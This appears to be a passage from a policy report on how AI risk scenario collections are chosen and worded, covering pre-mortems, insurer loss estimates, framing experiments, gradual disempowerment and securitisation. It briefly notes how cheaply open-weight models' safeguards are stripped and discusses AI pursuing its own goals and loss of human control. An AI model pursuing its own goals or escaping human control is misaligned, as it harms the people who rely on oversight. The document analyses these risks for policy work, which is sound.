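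The method fails when the scenarios are lopsided. The United States once derived a national list of capabilities from 15 planning scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism, and the list was skewed toward terrorism as a result. Those scenarios dated from the mid-2000s and continued to shape the list long after the threats had changed. The new collection has a milder version of the problem. Every scenario fits at least two of the UK government's five futures, but most fit Take-Off better than Slow Burn. Because each scenario counts equally, the choice of scenarios implicitly gives some possibilities more weight than others, as in the example with the January and July attacks.

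### Starting from the disaster

In a pre-mortem, a team assumes that a disaster has already happened and asks why it happened. The Belfer Center did this in October 2026 for an imagined major terrorist attack that AI had made possible. Casper explains in the Harvard Gazette that the group hoped either to help prevent the first such attack or to better inform the discussion afterwards, so that a second or third wouldn't follow. The second aim is sensible because governments often write rules in a hurry after an attack.

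The group concluded that such an attack would probably use either a private model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The developer of a private model can remove dangerous material from its training data, train it to refuse harmful requests, monitor what people ask and what the model does, and block suspicious users. Casper thinks these measures work well in combination. Most of them are useless once somebody has downloaded an open-weight model. Removing its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars at most, and about 15,000 models with their safeguards removed are already available on Hugging Face.

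Casper also estimates that open models are about six months behind the best private ones, and may match the hacking skills of mid-2026's strongest models by around Christmas. That gives the grid operator a rough deadline for separating its networks. In the UK government's Transformation Economy scenario, open models are about 18 months behind, so a plan tested only against that scenario could be a year late.

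A pre-mortem identifies possible causes of a disaster but not its likelihood, because the team assumes that the disaster happened. The choice of disaster also determines what the team finds. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. That doesn't contradict the Belfer Center's warning, since both kinds of harm could occur. But a team that asks only how one large attack happened will learn little about thousands of small acts of recruitment.

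Even among large attacks, planners tend to look at the same few. Casper says AI companies and government institutes are mainly concerned with biological, chemical and cyber risks. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should treat conventional attacks as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and hire terrorism experts to help. A bomb made from ordinary explosives could easily kill more than 50 people, the Belfer Center's threshold. If a company's safety tests cover only biological, chemical and cyber risks, its model could pass all of them and still help someone plan the bombing. People also tend to overlook whatever a list leaves out, so a second team should do its own pre-mortem before seeing the first team's list.

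### Asking insurers for a price

Governments also need to know what a disaster would cost. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes getting estimates from insurers, as the United States already does for terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress set up a programme in which the government and insurers share the losses from very large terrorist attacks. For this programme, the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office now describes an invented attack each year and asks insurers to estimate the losses. The first request for data, in 2016, was voluntary (Insurance Journal, 2016). Since 2017, all but the smallest insurers have had to take part, and at least 90% respond.

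In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia at about the same time as a malware attack on a large cloud provider. Insurers are given the exact coordinates of the crash and told to assume that cloud services return within 168 hours. They then estimate the total losses and how much they and the government would each have to cover. In another modelled case, an attack on nuclear power plants caused losses of more than $240 billion, above the MIT expert survey's $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe.

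Carpenter and colleagues want a similar yearly exercise for AI catastrophes. They point out that AI war games already exist but don't produce systematic estimates of losses. Insurers, they say, have the staff, computers and habits to provide these. The terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year. It also reaches far more firms than a private exercise would. The US programme had an estimated 700 or more participants in 2017, while Lloyd's of London had 57 in its own disaster scenarios in 2023.

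An estimate of this kind would improve the earlier calculation for the grid. Separating the operator's networks cost $30 million a year and halved the chance of a $5 billion blackout, so it was worth paying for if the chance of a successful attack was above 1.2% a year. If insurers found that the blackout would cost $8 billion, the threshold would fall to

$30 million ÷ (0.5 × $8 billion) = 0.75% a year.

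One objection is that AI disasters could be too large and unpredictable to insure, with one setting off another. Carpenter and colleagues reply that terrorism also looked uninsurable in 2001, and that much of the damage from an AI catastrophe would resemble damage insurers already know how to estimate. This is convincing for a blackout, which spoils food and closes factories whether the cause is AI or a storm, but less so for gradual loss of control, where much of the harm is political and would not lead to insurance claims.

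They also expect the exercise to calm exaggerated fears, because underwriting would give less weight to implausible catastrophes. That doesn't follow from the terrorism exercise. The Treasury chooses the event and insurers estimate the losses if it happens, which they could do accurately even for an almost impossible attack. To set a premium, an insurer also needs to know how often such events occur, and CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that data on the frequency and severity of AI losses are missing. The paper recommends a national database of AI incidents, modelled on the one for aviation safety.

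*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests a smaller step, which is for the Federal Insurance Office to choose an attack that uses AI as the scenario for its existing terrorism exercise. This would be quicker than creating a new programme, but it would leave out accidents, including the blackout caused by the operator's own AI system. The paper also recommends that regulators encourage insurers to study accumulation risk, the danger that one event leads to claims on many policies at once. For example, thousands of an insurer's customers might rely on the same AI model, and a fault in it could affect all of them on the same day.

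Exact instructions make the insurers' answers comparable, but the answers apply only to the event described. An insurer could reduce its exposure to the data centres in Virginia and still be ruined by an attack on a different group. Since at least 2020, the Treasury has used a new attack each year, which makes it harder for insurers to prepare for just one. An AI version of the exercise could also vary one assumption at a time within the same event. If losses were manageable when cloud services returned after 168 hours but enormous after 720, the government would know that restoring services quickly was worth paying for.

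## How the choice and wording of scenarios steer decision-makers

Two ministries could stress-test the same power grid plan and reach different conclusions because they used different scenario collections. Even when the underlying dangers are the same, readers' judgements depend on which scenarios are listed, how detailed each one is and how the list divides up the subject. Psychologists call this framing. The classic experiments on it are about cars, diplomacy and causes of death, so their results need to be tested on AI scenarios.

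### Readers overlook what isn't on the list

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people a diagram of the reasons why a car might not start. It had six named branches, such as the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for "all other problems". People estimated the share of failures that each branch would account for, and on average they assigned about 8% to "all other problems".

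A second group got the same diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. The first group had given those three about 39% in total, so the second group should have put about 47% under all other problems, but it put 14% there. Most of the missing share went to the battery and the other branches still shown. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

Some of this shift is reasonable. Someone whose diagram has no branch for the starting system might count a broken starter as a battery problem, and readers may assume that whoever drew the diagram included the main causes. That assumption is risky with AI scenarios, because a collection such as the *Loss of Control Playbook* leaves out scenarios whose financial cost nobody can estimate, however likely they are.

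A compiler could repeat the experiment with the causes of blackouts. Suppose one group of officials attributes 45% of blackouts to storms, 25% to equipment faults, 10% to attacks that use AI, 10% to mistakes by the operator's own AI, and 10% to everything else. A second group sees the list without the two AI causes. If omissions made no difference, this group would attribute 30% to everything else. If it attributes only 15%, then 15 of the 20 points that the first group gave to AI have shifted to storms and equipment faults. An "other risks" row in a collection therefore does little to make up for omitted scenarios.

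### Detail makes a story more believable

Adding a detail to a scenario can't make it more likely. A blackout in January, for example, can't be more likely than a blackout at any time of year. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that even professionals break this rule. Of 115 people at a forecasting conference, half judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. The other half judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations that year. The average estimates (geometric means, which limit the influence of a few high figures) were 0.14% for a suspension of relations and 0.47% for an invasion and a suspension together.

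The invasion makes the break in relations easier to imagine because it provides a reason for it. A scenario's pathway has the same effect. An official who doubts that AI could cause a blackout may find the idea much more plausible after reading how extremists download a model, find a flaw and reach the control systems, even though that is only one way it could happen.

Asking for a number of people instead of a percentage reduces the error. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second group. When students were asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, about 25% did.

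To test a collection of AI scenarios, a compiler could ask half of a group of officials how likely it is that an AI-assisted attack will cut power to a million people within five years. The other half would judge the version with the extremists, the downloaded model and the flaw. If the second half gives a higher rating, the extra detail has probably inflated it. The compiler could then ask both halves to imagine 1,000 countries with similar grids and estimate in how many the event would happen.

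Uneven detail is the bigger problem in practice. If a collection gives the grid attack three pages and job losses one line, the ratings will partly reflect the difference in length. But planners need the three pages to find places to intervene. A compiler can write a one-sentence version of every entry for people to rate and keep the full pathways for planning.

### Splitting a category makes it look bigger

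Tversky and Koehler (*Support Theory*, 1994) asked students to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. Some students judged a broad category of causes, and others judged the specific causes within it.

| Category | Judged as a whole | Judged in parts |
|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | 58% | Heart disease 22%, cancer 18%, other natural causes 33%: total 73% |
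| Unnatural causes | 32% | Accidents 32%, homicide 10%, other unnatural causes 11%: total 53% |

Splitting raised both totals. About nine in ten deaths in the United States are natural, so splitting moved the estimate for natural deaths closer to the truth and the estimate for unnatural deaths further from it.

Tversky and Koehler explain this with a quantity they call support, the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. If s(A) is the support for A and s(B) is the support for the alternative, the judged probability of A is

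s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose "an attack on the grid" has a support of 20 and "no attack" has 80, so the judged chance of an attack is 20%. If the compiler splits the attack into a software flaw with a support of 12, a bribed employee with 8 and a stolen password with 8, the total support for an attack becomes 28 and its judged chance rises to 28 ÷ 108, or 26%. The grid hasn't changed, but the list has reminded people of routes they hadn't considered. Fischhoff and colleagues found a similar effect in their car study, where a branch seemed more important to people when it was shown as two.

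How a collection groups risks can also affect budgets. Suppose an official with no strong views spreads $24 million evenly over the 24 subdomains of MIT's taxonomy. Socioeconomic and environmental harm has six subdomains and gets $6 million, while misinformation has two and gets $2 million. If the official spreads the money evenly over the seven main domains instead, each gets about $3.4 million.

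In the MIT survey, Saeri and colleagues asked a panel about each of 24 risks separately, and the panel put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 21.5%. Researchers repeating the survey could ask a random half of the panel for the chance of at least one catastrophe, which can't be lower than the chance for any single risk. If that half answered 15%, the two sets of figures couldn't both be right. Splitting the question into 24 risks would probably have raised the estimates, or the broad question would have lowered them.

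### Sudden events crowd out slow harm

A scenario usually has an actor, a starting point and a moment when things go wrong, but some of the worst outcomes might have none of these. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their societies through small changes, without any AI system seizing power.

Their argument starts from the fact that economies, governments and cultures have always needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so ordinary people have some influence even when the powerful would prefer to ignore them. If AI can do this work more cheaply, companies and governments that keep people in charge may lose out to those that don't. Each replacement makes sense by itself, but together they remove the reasons to take people's interests into account. The effects also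 spread, because companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. People might eventually be unable to reverse the process.

Countries that live on oil revenue are a rough parallel, since a government that doesn't depend on its citizens' taxes can more easily ignore them. The weakest part of the argument is the claim that everyone would lose control. If AI systems reliably obey their owners, the owners might keep a great deal of power, and a small group would rule rather than all of humanity being disempowered. Voters might also notice the trend early enough to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues think competition and the loss of bargaining power would make this difficult, but there is no past case to settle the question.

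The evidence that collections neglect slow harm comes from their contents, not from experiments on readers. The *Playbook* excluded human disempowerment because it was too uncertain to quantify. Incident trackers record events, and a gradual loss of influence has no date. The MIT survey asked about harm by 2030, so respondents would correctly give a low rating to a process that becomes catastrophic in 2040.

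Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared 967 entries in the MIT Repository with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Socioeconomic and environmental harms made up 18% of the entries but 4% of the incidents. They say this is partly because such harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace, so the news is less likely to report them. A policymaker who relied on the incidents would see these harms less than a quarter as often as one who relied on the Repository, which reflects what researchers focus on.

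To test a collection, a compiler can record how long each scenario takes from first cause to final harm, and whether the harm could be dated to a single day. If nearly every entry unfolds in less than a year, the compiler should look for slower ones. Slower scenarios can still have measurable steps. For gradual disempowerment, a maintainer could track the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on wages.

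### AI as a national-security issue

The wording of a scenario can suggest who should respond. Officials may think of secret operations and retaliation if a scenario describes an attack on the power grid as the work of a hostile state. If it describes the same attack as a failure to protect an essential service, they may think instead of safety rules and training staff to restart the grid.

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), by two researchers at ORCG, the group behind AI Risk Explorer, examines this difference in 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organisations and experts, and the press. Securitisation means coming to treat something as a security matter, which can justify exceptional measures. The paper distinguishes a threat-based version, with an enemy and an urgent danger to survival, from a risk-based version, which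 deals with conditions that could lead to harm and calls for precautions.

Researchers labelled passages in US policy documents by theme and counted the labels. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, militarisation made up 10.7% of the labels and regulation 3.3%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, militarisation made up 1.6% and regulation 20.3%. The commission's report also mentioned China 696 times.

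This shows that parts of the US government have described AI very differently. It is weaker evidence about why, because a security commission would be expected to write about military matters, and AI changed rapidly in the four years between the two documents. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think an institution's mandate affects how it describes AI, and that the administration's politics may too, though they call their evidence about politics inconclusive.

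They prefer risk-based language because they expect it to make long-term rules and international agreements easier. Threat-based language can draw resources away from other priorities and encourage an arms race. But they also describe national-security measures that would help everyone. For example, a government that makes AI developers limit their models' biological abilities only to protect its own citizens also makes other countries safer. These policy conclusions rest on theory and historical examples, since the labels measure only what the texts contain.

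The same language can also work against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that once policymakers equate national security with leadership in AI, they treat ordinary policy choices as questions of national survival, which makes it very hard to argue for meaningful rules. Major AI companies used this reasoning in their responses to a US government consultation on its AI plans. A minister who sees the grid attack as part of a contest with a rival state might therefore fund better cyber defences but reject a rule that delays the release of domestic models.

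### Do security risks get more attention?

TechTarget claims that policymakers often give immediate attention to cybersecurity, misuse and national-security risks, but treat fairness, transparency, effects on jobs and concentration of power as much less urgent. Its main example is a US executive order on voluntary early government access to advanced models, issued after reports that an Anthropic model could find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed. One order is weak evidence for a general pattern, and most of the people TechTarget quotes work for companies that sell AI or security products.

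MIT's map of governance documents allows a better test. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses it to examine 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026. A language model had classified how well each document covered each of the 24 risks. "Good" coverage means the document sets out clear measures against the risk, typically in at least a paragraph.

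The table compares these counts with the experts' average estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies take practical measures.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage | Experts' chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 112 | 48 | 12% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 | 12% |
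| Inequality and unemployment | 36 | 7 | 11% |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 251 | 41 | 7% |

The first five risks have almost the same rating, but the documents discuss the first two far more. They mention weapons and cyberattacks more than five times as often as concentration of power, and 48 documents cover weapons and cyberattacks well, while only one does so for concentration of power. Yet concentration of power was the second most common choice when the experts named their top three concerns.

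The paper's appendix swaps the definitions of "weapons and cyberattacks" and "fraud". If the counts are also swapped, weapons and cyberattacks would have 160 mentions and 62 documents with good coverage, which would make the gap even wider.

The division between security risks and everything else is too simple. It fits concentration of power and job losses well, but transparency less well. Hung and colleagues found 72 documents with good coverage of opaque AI systems, more than for weapons and cyberattacks, and 37 with good coverage of unfair discrimination. Only 10 had good coverage of AI pursuing its own goals, which is central to many catastrophic scenarios.

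Coverage of sectors is similarly uneven. National security appears in 415 of the documents, while finance and insurance appears in 93, although the experts typically rated finance "extremely vulnerable" to 17 of the 24 risks.

These figures measure attention and can't show whether governments respond faster. Testing that would require the dates of the first serious warning about each risk and the first binding rule. Hung and colleagues mention laws that took up to 664 days to pass, but don't compare the delays by type of risk. The documents they analyzed also include proposals that may never become law, and a narrow bill counts as much as a major executive order.

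The map mostly leaves out general laws. This affects both sides of the comparison, because competition law applies to AI companies and employment law applies to workers whom AI replaces, while ordinary criminal law covers hacking. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also says it hasn't finished validating the classifications.

Counting mentions would be even less reliable across countries. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) find that the United States, the EU and China increasingly use the same words, such as "safety" and "risk", for very different rules. In China, for example, security aims are tied to social stability and control of information.

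Framing is only one possible reason for the gap. Security agencies already have staff and powers to deal with attacks, while nobody is clearly responsible for dealing with concentrated power. People also disagree about how much concentration is too much. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a simpler explanation for the companies' own policies: no company will write binding rules against its own market power.

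### The distraction debate

Some critics, including the Distributed AI Research Institute, object that stories about human extinction distract from present harms, such as biased hiring systems.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this objection in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. They registered their plans in advance and ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then rated their concern about various risks.

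People were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, which assumes that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying more about one harm means worrying less about another.

The experiments are less informative about attention over months or years. A participant can worry about two things at once, but a minister who spends an hour on extinction can't spend the same hour on hiring systems. Participants also read only a few headlines, which is a much weaker experience than working through a collection of scenarios, and the experiments measured their stated concern rather than votes, budgets or laws.

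It would be unwise to assume that officials are immune to the errors seen in the earlier experiments. They have more time than the public, as well as expert staff and colleagues who can challenge a mistake, but expertise didn't protect the mechanics or the professional forecasters in those experiments. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The tasks differed from the earlier ones about cars and causes of death, but the politicians were as prone as other people to several common errors, or more so, and framing strongly affected how they dealt with risk.

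The finding that catastrophic scenarios don't distract people from present harms is harder to apply to officials, because they compete for time and money and survey participants don't. Still, privacy violations appear in 184 of the federal documents and unfair discrimination in 87, compared with 38 for AI pursuing its own goals, so catastrophic scenarios haven't pushed present harms off the agenda. But these counts don't show whether more documents would have covered discrimination if fewer people had talked about extinction.

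### Who chooses the entries

An author's job strongly affects which risks they write down. Rao and colleagues also collected the risks that developers describe in model cards, the documents that accompany AI models on Hugging Face. Socioeconomic and environmental harm made up under 2% of the developers' risks, compared with 18% of the researchers' entries in the MIT Repository. More than 44% of the developers' risks concerned discrimination and toxic content. Part of the difference comes from the type of document, since a developer writing a card for one speech-recognition model has little reason to discuss unemployment. But a compiler who gathered scenarios only from developers would find very few socioeconomic or environmental harms.

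Rao and colleagues point out that the comparison still leaves out users, affected communities, civil society groups, lawyers and specialists in fields such as healthcare, finance and energy. In the grid scenario, an energy specialist might know that a restart depends on one ageing control room, which few AI researchers would think to ask about.

Funders influence the choice earlier, by deciding which collections exist. Coefficient Giving, which supported AI Risk Explorer under its old name, also supported the fellowship that produced the AI Risk Navigator, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Two resources that seem independent may therefore both reflect one foundation's view of what is worth studying, though a shared funder doesn't prove that anybody interfered with the contents. At the end of 2024, ORCG had funding for its AI work through 2025 but reported funding shortages for its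 work in other areas, including pandemics and food supply. Policymakers who looked to the group for advice could therefore expect a steadier supply of material on AI than on the other dangers it studies.

Country and language also affect which scenarios are collected. The MIT Repository takes only English-language documents, and most of the experts in the MIT survey came from Europe or North America. ORCG's work in Latin America could help fill that gap if it draws on local specialists. Translating scenarios from English would make them easier to read there, but wouldn't add the dangers that local people know best.

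### How to check a collection

A reader can start by counting the entries in each class, once using the compiler's own classes and once using another scheme, because a class that looks large may just have more subdivisions. The reader can also count the slow scenarios separately and note who paid for the collection and where its authors work.

The next step is to compare each class's share of entries with its share of recorded incidents and with the level of expert concern. In Rao and colleagues' comparison, for example, misinformation made up 6% of the MIT entries but 13% of the incidents, and malicious use made up 17% of the entries and 22% of the incidents. A class with many incidents and few entries may deserve more scenarios, unless its incident count is high only because newspapers like to report that kind of incident. A class with few incidents but high expert concern, such as concentration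 of power, needs a closer look before anyone removes entries from it. None of the three measures gives the correct share, but a large gap between them needs an explanation.

The next step requires other people. Ask a separate group to write its own list before it sees the collection, and include people from the fields and countries that the compilers lack. The overlap gives a rough estimate of how much is missing. Suppose the collection has 40 scenarios and the group writes 20, of which 10 are already in the collection. The collection contains half of what the group thought of, so it may contain about half of all the relevant scenarios:

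(40 × 20) ÷ 10 = 80.

Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The calculation assumes that the two lists are independent, but both groups will probably think of the famous scenarios first. That makes the overlap too large and the estimate of how many scenarios are missing too low.

Finally, compilers can test whether wording affects ratings by rewording some entries and having people rate them again. One random half of a group could rate a short version and the other half a long one. The same test works for a merged and a divided category, or for an event described as a hostile attack and as a failure to protect a service. The two versions must describe the same event, or it must at least be known which is more likely. Otherwise, a difference in ratings would not show that the wording mattered.

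The groups also have to be big enough to detect a difference between the versions. In the MIT survey, individual estimates for weapons and cyberattacks had a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. With that much disagreement, a test needs about 130 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect, or about 33 per version for a 20-point effect. A ministry that can't find 260 officials could ask fewer people to rate both versions several weeks apart, though some will remember their first answer. If the wording does change the ratings, the compiler should publish both figures with the exact text people read.
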